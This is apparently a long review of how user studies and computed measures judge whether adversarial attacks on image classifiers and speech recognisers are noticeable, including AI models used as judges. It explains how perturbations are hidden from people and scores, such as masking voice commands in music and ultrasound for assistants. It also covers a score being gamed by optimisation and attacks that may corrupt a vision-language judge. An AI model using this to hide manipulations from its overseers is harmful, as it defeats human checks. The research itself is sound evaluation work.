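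The teams also disagreed about SemAdv, which shifts the colours of the whole image. Bhattad and colleagues called its images unrealistic and easy to distinguish, but gave no score from their user study. In SCOOTER, however, SemAdv had a smaller gap than cAdv. The task and the checks were nearly the same for both attacks, so they are unlikely to explain why cAdv did worse. The hardened model could explain the difference if cAdv had to make larger changes to fool it, while SemAdv was less affected.

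An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would run cAdv on the same photographs with the same settings and goal, once against the ordinary model and once against the hardened one. They would then randomly assign participants from one platform to rate single images without a time limit, to choose the more realistic of two images after three seconds, or to make that choice with unlimited time. All participants would get the same neutral instructions and take the same checks. The researchers would analyse the results with and without the participants who failed the checks.

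If people rated the images made for the ordinary model as nearly real, the main explanation would be the hardened model. If people still chose the images made for the hardened model about 47% of the time after three seconds, the main explanation would be the short exposure or the task, and the results from the group with unlimited time would show which. An easier first step would be to show the existing public SCOOTER images beside their originals for three seconds.

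### Consent when a study hides its purpose

Studies of what people notice need ethics review even if the risk is small. The University of Kansas's review programme approved the *Hide and Seek* user studies, and participants saw an information statement before they began. The SCOOTER consent form explains the study's purpose, states that participants can withdraw at any time, and warns that the researchers may reject careless work. The researchers had little to conceal from participants in these studies, because the task was to look for altered images.

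A study of unsuspecting users is more difficult, since explaining its purpose would change what people notice. Researchers can often solve this without lying by not mentioning the attacks. They can truthfully say "We are studying how people judge photographs" even if some of the photographs contain attacks, but telling participants that every image is an ordinary photograph would be deception. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no workable alternative exists. It prohibits deception about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

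The code also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can and let people withdraw their data. Researchers can ask what participants noticed and record the answers before revealing the attack. After that, the participants are no longer unsuspecting and may tell other workers about the study, so each new test needs new participants and preferably a new cover story.

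## Image distance measures as substitutes for human judgement

Studies with people take weeks and cost money, and a new test usually needs new participants. A computer can compare two images in a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time. Many researchers therefore rely on a perceptual metric, a computed score meant to predict how different or degraded two images seem to people. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists four such scores for evaluating imperceptibility but notes that they don't always match what people see.

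### How the main measures work

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes to the pixel values:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. If every value in an image changes by 8, the mean squared error (MSE) is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 decibels. For images of the same size, PSNR is the 2-norm on another scale, so, like the 2-norm, it ignores where the changes are and what they look like. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slightly rotated or shifted photograph, which people can hardly tell from the original even though the pixel distance is large.

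The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For matching windows x and y,

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)] × [(2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)] × [(σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ is its standard deviation, σxy is the covariance of the two windows, and the Cs are small constants that prevent division by zero. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

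SSIM, unlike PSNR, falls more when noise is added to a plain area than to a textured one. If an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4, SSIM with the usual constants drops to about 0.79 in a window of plain sky, but only to 0.997 in a window of foliage with a standard deviation of 50. People also find noise much easier to see on a clean background, as Liu and colleagues observed in *Hide and Seek*. But SSIM gives a window in the corner as much weight as one on a face, and researchers often calculate it from brightness alone, which leaves out colour.

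Colour-difference formulas first convert each pixel to a lightness L, a position a between green and red, and a position b between blue and yellow. The simplest formula is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

Colours that are equally far apart on these scales look roughly equally different, which is not true of the red, green and blue values that image files store. The formula still compares one pixel at a time, so it ignores patterns and surroundings. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which alters photographs to stop others from animating them with AI, makes its changes on these scales. The paper argues that people notice such changes less, even though they worsen PSNR and SSIM scores. Of the six methods it compares, its own has the lowest SSIM (0.80) but the third-best LPIPS. These results are consistent with the argument, but they are all computed scores, so they can't establish what people notice.

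Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out the steps. The computer runs both images through an image classifier and records the activations, which are the numbers that each layer produces at each position. It scales the activations at every position to length 1, divides each layer's by the square root of its number of positions, and joins them all into one long list, φ(x). The distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

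d(x1, x2) = ‖φ(x1) − φ(x2)‖₂

The original version of LPIPS weights a classifier's activations to fit a dataset of human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out. LPIPS reflects edges and textures because classifiers respond to them, but it misses anything the chosen classifier doesn't respond to.

Other measures compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet distance summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its network features:

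FD = ‖μ1 − μ2‖² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1Σ2)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Researchers use it mainly to judge image generators, whose pictures have no originals. It never compares an altered image with its own original, and a few glaring failures can disappear in the averages.

Some researchers interpret such scores cautiously. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average LPIPS rises from 0.09 at a pixel budget of 8 to 0.40 at 32. The paper presents the lower figure as evidence of lower measured distortion and does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible.

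### The threshold experiment

If a distance measure matched human perception, all just-noticeable changes to an image would be the same distance from the original, whatever the kind of change. Sen and colleagues tested this by changing photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten ways, called directions. For eight directions, they chose by hand which colour values to change: a single red value, 288 values (in scattered dots, a small central rectangle or the area around the animal's eyes), 30,603 values in a central square, or all 268,203. The other two directions came from the single-step attack algorithm that Goodfellow and colleagues used on their panda image and from an attack algorithm that repeats smaller steps.

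Participants started with the unaltered photograph and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They could press the left arrow key to go back, as far as the original. They submitted the image when the change became just noticeable. In the hand-made directions, each step moved every chosen value by 1, and participants could give up if they still saw no change after 128 steps.

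The researchers added four trials to check whether participants were paying attention. Heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20 of each trial, and the researchers kept only people who submitted between steps 18 and 22 in all four. Of 68 experienced Mechanical Turk workers, 42 passed.

For each photograph and measure d, the researchers calculated a condition number:

κ(d) = largest distance at which a change becomes noticeable / smallest distance at which a change becomes noticeable

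The largest and smallest are taken over the ten directions. A measure that matched perception perfectly would have a κ of 1. These are the results when the threshold for each direction is the median among participants who did not give up:

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1-norm | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| Pixel 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Pixel 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
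| Pixel infinity-norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance between histograms of pixel values | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| 2-norm between features of a deep network | 512 | 683 | 381 |

(The macaw's 1-norm figure is probably a misprint for 49,559, which is what its 2-norm and 3-norm figures imply.)

No measure came close to 1. The 3-norm and the infinity-norm did best, but even they were wrong by a factor of 11 to 18. LPIPS was not tested. The deep-network row uses only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, an image classifier. The attack algorithms targeted the same classifier, which probably enlarged the measured distances in their two directions.

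### Two ways for a limit to be wrong

Attack researchers commonly limit the infinity-norm to 8. In the cat photograph, Inception v3 began to classify the cat as a lynx when the change to the small central rectangle reached 20, but people didn't notice the change until it reached 35. A defender who prepares only for changes of up to 8 would ignore images with changes between 20 and 34, and a human inspector would miss them too. Sen and colleagues call this a type I error.

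The panda shows the opposite mistake, a type II error. People noticed the single-step attack at 4, so a limit of 8 includes attacks that an inspector would catch. Changing the limit can't solve the problem as long as the measure is wrong. Lowering it below 4 would exclude the panda attack that people noticed, but all the dangerous cat images would still be outside the limit. Raising it to 35 would include those images, but also more panda attacks that people notice.

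### Do the results depend on extreme cases?

The huge values of κ come mostly from comparing a change to one red value with a change to the whole picture. In the hand-made directions, the p-norm is a × s^(1/p), where a is the number of steps and s is the number of values changed. For the panda, the published figures imply thresholds of 34.5 steps for a single value and 9.5 for the whole picture, so the 1-norms are 34.5 and about 2.5 million. Real attacks would rarely change only one red value, so κ exaggerates how badly the 1-norm would perform in practice.

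The pixel norms still fail when the single-value changes are excluded. The medians published for some of the panda's other directions give a κ of at least 285 for the 1-norm, 9 for the 2-norm and 3.3 for the 3-norm. For the infinity-norm, κ stays at about 14, because people noticed the single-step attack at 4 but scattered red dots only at 57.5.

SSIM's figures above 11,000 probably have a similar cause. Changing one value out of 268,203 leaves SSIM almost exactly at 1, so 1 − SSIM is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a very large ratio. An earlier version of the paper, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), includes a better test. It compared panda images changed just enough for people to notice, in two directions that both affect the whole picture. SSIM differed significantly between the two directions (p ≈ 10⁻⁹), so it fails on broad changes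 too, though by how much is less clear.

Another problem is that the table leaves out participants who gave up, who account for 13.2% of all answers and about half of those for single-value changes. If the single-value threshold for the panda were really 129 steps, the 3-norm's κ would fall from 17.8 to below 5, while the infinity-norm's would rise from 14 to about 32. Sen and colleagues also calculated κ from the first quartile, which includes the people who gave up but is biased towards more sensitive observers. The lowest κ they found this way was 5.7, for the 3-norm on the macaw.

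The most convincing result comes from two of the changes to the cat, in which the researchers altered 288 red values by the same amount, so every p-norm gives the two images the same distance from the original. People noticed the change at a median of 37 steps when the altered pixels were around the eyes and 62 when they were scattered. This comparison does not depend on κ or extreme directions. With the panda, people noticed a change to the central square at 6 steps and a change to the whole picture at 9.5, although at the same step no p-norm gives the whole-picture change a smaller distance. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge stood out against the black-and-white animal.

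As in any adjustment task, the thresholds also depend on how cautious the participants were. They were told to stop as soon as they noticed a change and that their pay would depend on performance. If each person was about equally cautious throughout, the effect of caution largely cancels out in comparisons between directions, such as the eyes and the scattered dots, but not in comparisons between a threshold and the limit of 8. If everyone had waited until the change was twice as large, the panda's threshold would have been 8, and there would have been almost no type II error.

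The display probably made changes easier to see, because each key press replaced the picture in place and a small jump in brightness is easy to notice. An inspector looking at a still image would probably have higher thresholds, which would make the type I error for the cat photograph worse. All participants saw the trials in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected some directions more than others. With only three photographs, the experiment can disprove a general claim about a norm but can't estimate how wrong the norm is on average.

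### Ranking attacks

A measure that fails this test might still put attacks in roughly the right order. Liu and colleagues calculated 24 measures for the attacks in *Hide and Seek* and compared them with how often people detected each attack. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For measures where a higher score means more similar images, the table reverses the sign:

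| Measure | Original beside the suspect image | Samples from the same dataset | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Spectral angle (change in the balance of colours) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2-norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Infinity-norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Even simple measures did well when participants could see the original image. They did worse when participants couldn't see it, which makes sense because they all measure distance from that image. LPIPS declined least among the measures shown. The study had only 23 attack settings, so these figures are imprecise. A rough 95% interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

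The bright square patch attack changes the image less than the Nashville filter attack does, as measured by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. But people who did not have the original for comparison noticed the patch far more often than the filter.

The measures are more useful for comparing attacks of one kind. Among attacks that spread noise over the image, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.81 with detection by people who had samples, and 0.75 with detection by people who had no reference. The infinity-norm's correlations were 0.05 and 0.04, partly because many of these attacks had the same pixel budget, so their infinity-norms hardly differed.

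Smaller studies also found mismatches between distance measures and human judgement. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty observers picked the five images closest to an original, and ranking the images by 1-norm gave a different order. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, report that the 2-norm and other measures are not linearly related to what people notice. This is a weaker objection to using the measures, because detection normally follows an S-shaped curve, and a measure could rank attacks perfectly without being linear.

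*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) compares three ways of altering photographs to disrupt face-swapping software. The 72 participants scored images for visible flaws, and gave one of the two worst scores to 7.4% of the originals and to 34.5%, 61.1% and 74.1% of the three methods' images. CLIP-IQA, a learned quality score, ranked the methods in the same order. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, swapped the two worst methods. With only three methods, a random order would match the participants' order one time in six.

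### Why do correlations of 0.94 and 0.3 both appear?

Laidlaw and colleagues report much closer agreement between LPIPS and human judgement. They showed Mechanical Turk workers an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven attacks, each at three strengths. Workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Average LPIPS, computed with the early image classifier AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers.

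In SCOOTER, the measures seem to match human judgement much less well for single images. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures with people's ratings of each altered image, separately for each attack. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, did best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DA, but at most 0.14 for the other four attacks, including a slightly negative value for cAdv.

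The two studies measure different things. Laidlaw and colleagues' figure of 0.94 is based on averages over many images, for attacks that they ran at small, medium and large strengths. It shows that LPIPS can distinguish weak attacks from strong ones. SCOOTER's correlations measure how well image distances predict which images within one attack look more modified. This is harder to predict, especially when people find nearly all the images obviously modified.

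Noise in the human ratings also limits SCOOTER's correlations. The published counts imply fewer than two ratings per altered image for NCF, so even a perfect measure would have correlated poorly. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation with those ratings was still only 0.10. These scores therefore aren't a reliable way to tell whether people will notice the alteration in a particular image.

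### Comparing whole sets of images

Fazlija and colleagues also calculated set-level measures, using features from DINOv2, a vision model. By Fréchet distance, NCF, the attack that people found most obvious, came out best:

| Attack | Order by people (1 = least visible) | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 240 |
| ACA | 2 | 793 | 0.235 | 1,270 |
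| SemAdv | 3 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 420 |
| DA | 4 | 696 | 0.408 | 1,340 |
| cAdv | 5 | 548 | 0.074 | 910 |
| NCF | 6 | 147 | 0.067 | 2,740 |

The ranking by Fréchet distance is almost exactly the reverse of people's ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.94. NCF also came first when the researchers combined all their set-level measures with TOPIQ. They conclude that objective measures alone are not dependable.

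Differences in the number of images may explain much of this reversal. The researchers compared each attack's successful images with the same 2,966 photographs, and NCF succeeded far more often than AdvPP, so its set was larger. Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small sets, because a few hundred images give a poor estimate of a large covariance matrix. A small set also covers fewer of the original subjects. Kernel distance compares average similarities between pairs of images and has a standard estimate that avoids the small-sample bias. It put SemAdv first and AdvPP second, but its rank correlation with people's judgements was still only 0.2.

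DINOv2 may also be insensitive to recolouring, because its training includes random colour changes. A fairer test would use the same number of images from each attack, all made from the same originals. Even then, a good score for a whole set of images would not show that people miss the changes in individual images. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports a similar limitation with satellite images, where common measures were sensitive to severe damage but did not necessarily capture the details people use to judge realism.

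### Using a measure during training

Despite these faults, attacks and defences need computed measures. An attack algorithm may adjust an image hundreds of times and has to check the distance at every step, which rules out asking people. Computed measures also let other teams repeat a result exactly.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a model should ideally withstand every change that people can't see. Nobody can calculate the true perceptual distance between two images, so they used the distance measure LPIPS instead. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, repeatedly searches for an image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original that the model gets badly wrong, then trains the model on it.

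One study tested models on 100 ImageNet categories with five kinds of attack not based on LPIPS, including noise, recolouring and small spatial shifts. It set the strengths so that people noticed the attacks about equally often. A model trained with LPIPS classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for a model trained against 2-norm attacks and 0.5% for one trained against infinity-norm attacks. This is good evidence that LPIPS covers a wider range of changes than a pixel norm.

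The gain came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where the LPIPS-trained model was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary model. Under infinity-norm attacks it scored 45.0%, below the 55.7% of the model trained specifically against them. Its accuracy fell to 2.4% under the researchers' strongest LPIPS-based attack.

### Why optimising a score makes it less reliable

A measure can match people's judgements on ordinary images and still fail on images that an algorithm has chosen for their good scores. Suppose the scores and people's judgements both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3. If an attacker makes 1,000 versions of an image and keeps the one with the best score, it will score about 3.2 standard deviations better than average, but its alterations will be only about one standard deviation less visible to people than average, because the rest of its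 apparent advantage is error in the measure.

Attack algorithms can seek out errors in the measure by following its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to improve the score. Learned measures are neural networks and have the same weaknesses as the classifiers under attack. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes an attack on image-quality measures that uses one fixed noise pattern to raise the score of almost any picture.

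Some developers try to make these measures harder to manipulate. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) describes LipSim, a similarity measure with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image can affect the score only slightly. The guarantee prevents some manipulation, but it doesn't ensure that the score matches human perception.

The best check is to show people the optimised images. Laidlaw and colleagues included two attacks that optimise against LPIPS in their study, and the correlation of 0.94 covers those attacks. Anyone who uses LPIPS to build a stronger attack would need to repeat the test, because the new attack may exploit different errors. Reporting a second measure that the attack did not optimise also helps, but it is a weaker safeguard because measures built on similar networks may share errors.

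### AI models as judges

Researchers can also have an AI model rate the images. In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as their human participants and had it rate all 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 altered images in SCOOTER, one at a time. They estimate that rating a full set of altered images this way costs at most about $4.90, compared with $293 for a study with people.

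GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. For four of the attacks, it rated 89% to 95% of the images as modified, but the share was only 61.4% for ACA and 29.5% for AdvPP. On average, it placed AdvPP's images on the "real" side of the scale, while people placed them on the "modified" side.

GPT-4o called 29.5% of the AdvPP images modified, but this figure understates its sensitivity. It called at most 4.2% of the real photographs modified, so its d′ for AdvPP was at least 1.2. It rated the AdvPP images much lower than real ones but had a high threshold for calling an image modified. Ranking the attacks by the gap between its average ratings of real and altered images gives nearly the same order as people's judgements. Only DA is out of place, and the rank correlation is 0.83. With only six attacks, this is weak evidence, but the ranking matches people's far better than the one based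 on the Fréchet distance.

Fazlija and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o as a first screen, which seems reasonable for rejecting obvious attacks before paying participants. A favourable rating is less useful because the model missed most images from the subtlest attack. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the model also rate real photographs and reporting the difference in ratings, or by asking it to choose which of two images is altered.

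GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its results don't carry over to current models. Recent work on AI judges includes designs that would suit studies of attacks, though neither of the two papers described here tests adversarial images. In *The Image Reconstruction Game*, models redraw images from descriptions, and people and three language models judge the results using the same similarity scale from 0 to 10 and the same forced choice. The paper also tests whether models favour their own pictures. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge via Perceptual Perturbation* (2026) trains models to be better judges and compares them with people on grading, pairwise choices and rankings.

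A more capable judge could also be less independent, because some attacks, such as those in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, target the same kind of vision-language model that would serve as the judge. If the perturbation also affects how the judge processes the image, a high rating may only mean that the attack worked. Researchers who use an AI judge should therefore compare its ratings with people's on a sample of images from each new attack, and repeat the comparison whenever the judge changes.

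## Listening tests for audio attacks

An attacker who adds sound to a recording can measure how strong the added sound is, just as an attacker who alters an image can measure a pixel norm. Neither measurement shows where the change falls. The location is important in audio because a loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible.

### Why a stronger sound can be harder to hear

One sound can make another harder to hear, an effect called masking. When a tone plays at 1,000 hertz, other tones at nearby frequencies must be louder to be heard. The tone has little effect at distant frequencies, where the listener's hearing threshold is about the same as in quiet. MP3 encoders use masking to shrink files by storing less of the detail that the rest of the music hides.

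Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned masking into a score for attacks on speech-to-text systems. They divide a recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and measure the level at each frequency. Then they look for maskers, which are peaks that exceed the threshold in quiet and are stronger than anything close to them. Each masker raises the threshold around its own frequency. Combining these raised thresholds with the threshold in quiet gives θ(k), the level below which a sound at frequency k should be inaudible. If the perturbation has level p(k) there, its audible excess over K frequencies is

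excess = (1/K) × Σ max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Suppose a window has four frequency bands with thresholds of 20, 45, 50 and 25 decibels. A perturbation of 30 decibels in the first band is 10 above the threshold, so the excess averaged over the four bands is 2.5. A perturbation of 45 decibels in the third band has about 32 times as much power, but its excess is zero because it is below that band's threshold. Someone who compared only the decibels would wrongly conclude that the first perturbation is better hidden.

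The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 10 × log₁₀(original audio's power / perturbation's power), so a higher figure means a weaker perturbation. It doesn't account for timing. A short hiss lowers the SNR by the same amount whether it coincides with a loud word or fills the pause afterwards, where people hear it easily.

The excess score is still only a prediction. Its thresholds come from a general model of hearing rather than the listener's own hearing, and they depend on the playback volume, which the audio file does not set. Qin and colleagues assume that the loudest component plays at 96 decibels. This is cautious because most people listen at lower volumes, but only listeners can confirm that a perturbation below the thresholds is inaudible.

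### ABX tests, opinion scores and MUSHRA

In an audio ABX test, A and B are the original clip and the attacked version, and the listener decides which one X repeats. Most versions of the test let the listener switch freely among the three. The researcher has to match the clips' volume and starting points, since a slight mismatch could reveal the answer.

Short ABX tests easily miss audible differences. With 16 trials, a listener needs 12 correct answers for a significant result at the 5% level, because someone who is guessing gets 12 or more right only 3.8% of the time. A listener with a d′ of 1 gets about 59% of ABX trials right, so they have only about a 15% chance of reaching 12. To support a claim that nobody can hear the attack, researchers need many more trials and an equivalence test.

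Mean opinion scores are averages of ratings on a five-point scale. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which publishes standards for telephone and broadcast sound, describes two versions in its recommendation P.800. In one, listeners hear a single recording and rate its quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). This resembles a test of naturalness, since listeners have no original to compare it with. In the other, they hear the original first and then rate the degradation in the second recording from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (inaudible).

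The second scale has a category for inaudible changes, but averaging hides how many people chose it. An average of 4.5 could mean that half the listeners heard no change (a rating of 5) and half heard one that didn't bother them (a rating of 4). The share of ratings below 5 is more informative, as long as researchers also play some pairs of identical original recordings and report how often listeners rate those below 5.

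MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") is a listening test defined in ITU recommendation BS.1534. The listener gets the original, labelled as such, and several unlabelled versions of the same passage. One of these is a second copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and another is a deliberately degraded version, called an anchor. The ITU's low anchor removes everything above 3,500 hertz, which makes music sound like it's coming over a poor telephone line. The listener switches between the versions and rates each unlabelled one from 0 to 100, in five bands from "bad" to "excellent". Researchers discard the ratings of anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 for more than 15% of the passages.

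The hidden reference shows whether listeners can recognise the original, and the anchor keeps the lower end of the scale similar from one set to the next. But MUSHRA listeners grade quality, so the test cannot show that a change is inaudible. A listener may hear a faint hiss and still give the recording 95 because it sounds excellent. An obviously bad anchor may also make small flaws seem unimportant. The ITU intends MUSHRA for moderate losses of quality and has a separate recommendation, BS.1116, for small ones. In a BS.1116 test, the listener hears the labelled original and two unlabelled recordings, one of which is also the original, and grades the two unlabelled recordings.

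MUSHRA can provide evidence in the other direction. If listeners regularly rate an attack below the hidden reference, they must be hearing some difference.

### Headphones, hearing and file formats

Listening tests usually ask for headphones because laptop loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies weakly and room noise covers faint sounds. A common way to check online whether people comply is to play three tones and ask which is the quietest. One tone is quieter than the others, and another has its left and right channels in opposite phase. Over loudspeakers, those channels partly cancel in the air, so people tend to choose that tone by mistake. Someone guessing would get at least five of six such questions right less than 2% of the time.

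Headphones are the right choice for testing what a careful listener can hear. If an attack plays through a smart speaker in a kitchen, a test with that speaker in an ordinary room would better estimate what the speaker's owner hears.

Hearing checks matter most for attacks near the limits of hearing. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes commands carried at 17,000 to 22,000 hertz, which distortion in a microphone turns back into speech that an assistant can process. The paper concludes from a user study that people could not tell this audio from the same background sound without the commands. The attack relies mainly on the limited range of human hearing, which shrinks with age. A teenager may hear a tone at 17,000 hertz that a 50-year-old cannot, so a panel of older adults could make such an attack look better hidden than it is. Researchers should test each listener with quiet tones at the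 relevant frequencies, or at least report listeners' ages.

The file format can spoil a test too. If a survey website converts recordings to MP3, the encoder may discard the sounds that the attacker hid by masking. Participants would then hear a cleaner recording than the one that fooled the model, and the converted file might no longer fool it. Uncompressed files avoid the problem.

### Commands hidden in songs and speech

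*CommanderSong* (2018) was an early attack that hid voice commands in music. About 65% of the people surveyed heard abnormal noise, but only about 2% thought the song itself had been altered. Most of those who heard noise presumably blamed the loudspeaker or a bad recording.

In the same year, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used the masking model from MP3 compression to decide where to put the perturbation. Listeners in the test wore headphones in a soundproofed chamber, which gave them a good chance of hearing faint changes.

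The first test measured how well people understood the recordings. Twenty-two listeners each typed out what they heard in nine original recordings, nine attacks and three recordings of the perturbation by itself, replaying them as often as they liked. The listeners made a fair number of mistakes because none was a native English speaker and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacks. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbations alone.

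This is good evidence that the attacks kept their original meaning and that the hidden commands were unintelligible, but not that the attacks sounded like the originals. People can transcribe a sentence perfectly while hearing noise behind it.

The second test used MUSHRA. Thirty people took part, and the researchers excluded three under the exclusion rules. The other 27 rated nine sets of recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. The anchor in each set was a version of the attack made without the masking model, instead of the ITU's anchor. Listeners rated the versions made with masking significantly higher, so masking made the attack less objectionable. However, the scores are hard to compare with those from other MUSHRA tests because the anchor was unusual.

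Listeners usually rated the originals above the attacks, except in one set, a recording of birdsong, where they often gave both similar scores. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a real victim would not have the original for comparison. This is a fair argument that the attack could sound natural to a victim, but the ratings still show that most of the changes were audible.

### What listeners heard in Qin and colleagues' attacks

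Qin and colleagues asked more direct questions. They compared their masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's earlier method, which keeps the perturbation quiet but ignores masking. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, asked them to wear headphones and gave each person 20 tasks of one kind, with recordings they could replay. They excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers.

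The researchers also made a version of the masked attack that was meant to survive being played aloud in a room, and ran the same three experiments on it. The results were very different:

| Answer | Unaltered audio | Earlier attack | Masked attack | Masked attack built for playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This recording contains noise" | 19% (6% in the playback study) | 66% | 23% | 83% |
| "These two recordings differ" (one is the original) | 15% | 76% | 24% | 71% |
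| Chose the original as the more natural of two | 50% expected | 82% | 66% | 89% |

Carlini and Wagner had compared the level of their perturbation to the background noise of a quiet room. In this test, people noticed noise in about two-thirds of the recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method, although these recordings targeted a different speech-to-text system. When listeners compared the two attacks directly, they preferred the masked one 83% of the time.

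Qin and colleagues call the masked attack "effectively imperceptible". They define imperceptible as meaning that listeners cannot tell the attack from the original, and by that definition two of the three experiments contradict the claim. Listeners chose the original 66% of the time when they could compare the recordings, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Answers about whether two recordings differ imply a d′ slightly under 1. These are rough estimates from pooled answers, but neither is close to zero.

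The researchers consider the noise question the closest to a real attack, because a victim hears only one recording. For this question, the rates of 23% and 19% give a d′ of only 0.14, and the difference was not significant. But the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. If the tasks were spread evenly, each rate is based on about 170 answers, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +11 percentage points. The interval would be wider if answers from the same person were correlated. The question may also have missed some changes, since a listener who heard a slightly rough voice could truthfully report no background noise.

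Practice made people about 3% better at telling attacks from clean audio in the second half of the tasks. The other recordings they heard mattered more. Listeners reported noise in 19% of clean recordings in the first study but in only 6% in the playback study, where many of the attacks were obviously noisy. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obvious examples made clean audio easier to recognise. Similarly, in SCOOTER, people rated real photographs as more real when the fakes were crude.

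The ordinary masked attack, which people could barely hear, succeeded every time when the researchers fed the file straight into the model, but never after they simulated the echoes of a room. The version built for playback succeeded in about half the simulated trials, but listeners heard noise in 83% of its recordings. A paper that quoted the first version's audibility and the second version's success rate would wrongly suggest that a single attack was both hard to hear and effective in a room. Researchers should measure audibility and success on the same files, under the same playback conditions.

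### A defence that makes attacks audible

Masking can also help defenders. In 2021, one team removed all sound below the masking thresholds from audio and trained a speech recogniser on what remained. Attackers could no longer hide commands in sounds that people don't hear. The team could also raise the thresholds by a safety margin to remove more sound.

With a margin of 12 decibels, only two of 50 attempted attacks succeeded, and in those two the added noise averaged about 16 decibels stronger than the speech. With a margin of 14 decibels, none succeeded. But the word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 5.9% for an unprotected recogniser to 7.8%.

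The team tested how audible the attacks were to 355 Mechanical Turk workers, who each rated six sets of recordings in a MUSHRA test. Each set contained the original, an anchor, an attack on an unprotected recogniser and attacks on a defended one at three margins. To be fair to the attacker, the team picked the examples with the least noise at the largest margin. The defenders wanted to show that people do hear the attack, and MUSHRA suits that purpose better than it suits claims of inaudibility.

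The kind of recording explained about 76% of the variation in the ratings. This is weak evidence that the attacks sounded different from each other, because the original and the anchor would get very different ratings even if all four attacks sounded the same. A better test of the defence is how much lower people rate attacks on the defended recogniser than the attack on the unprotected one. That comparison is needed for the smaller margins, but at the largest margin the noise is much stronger than the speech, so listeners would almost certainly notice it.

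The workers could use headphones or loudspeakers as long as they reported which. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings, but the differences between recordings were similar for both groups.

### Sounds that people hear and dismiss

Attacks played through the air usually need a stronger perturbation, so their designers often settle for a sound that people hear but do not understand or suspect. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) hid short phrases in a Bach cello suite and a pop song, then played them through a loudspeaker and over the radio. The six recordings they describe worked every time, with signal-to-noise ratios from 13.4 decibels down to 0.2. At 0.2 decibels, the perturbation has about 95% as much power as the music.

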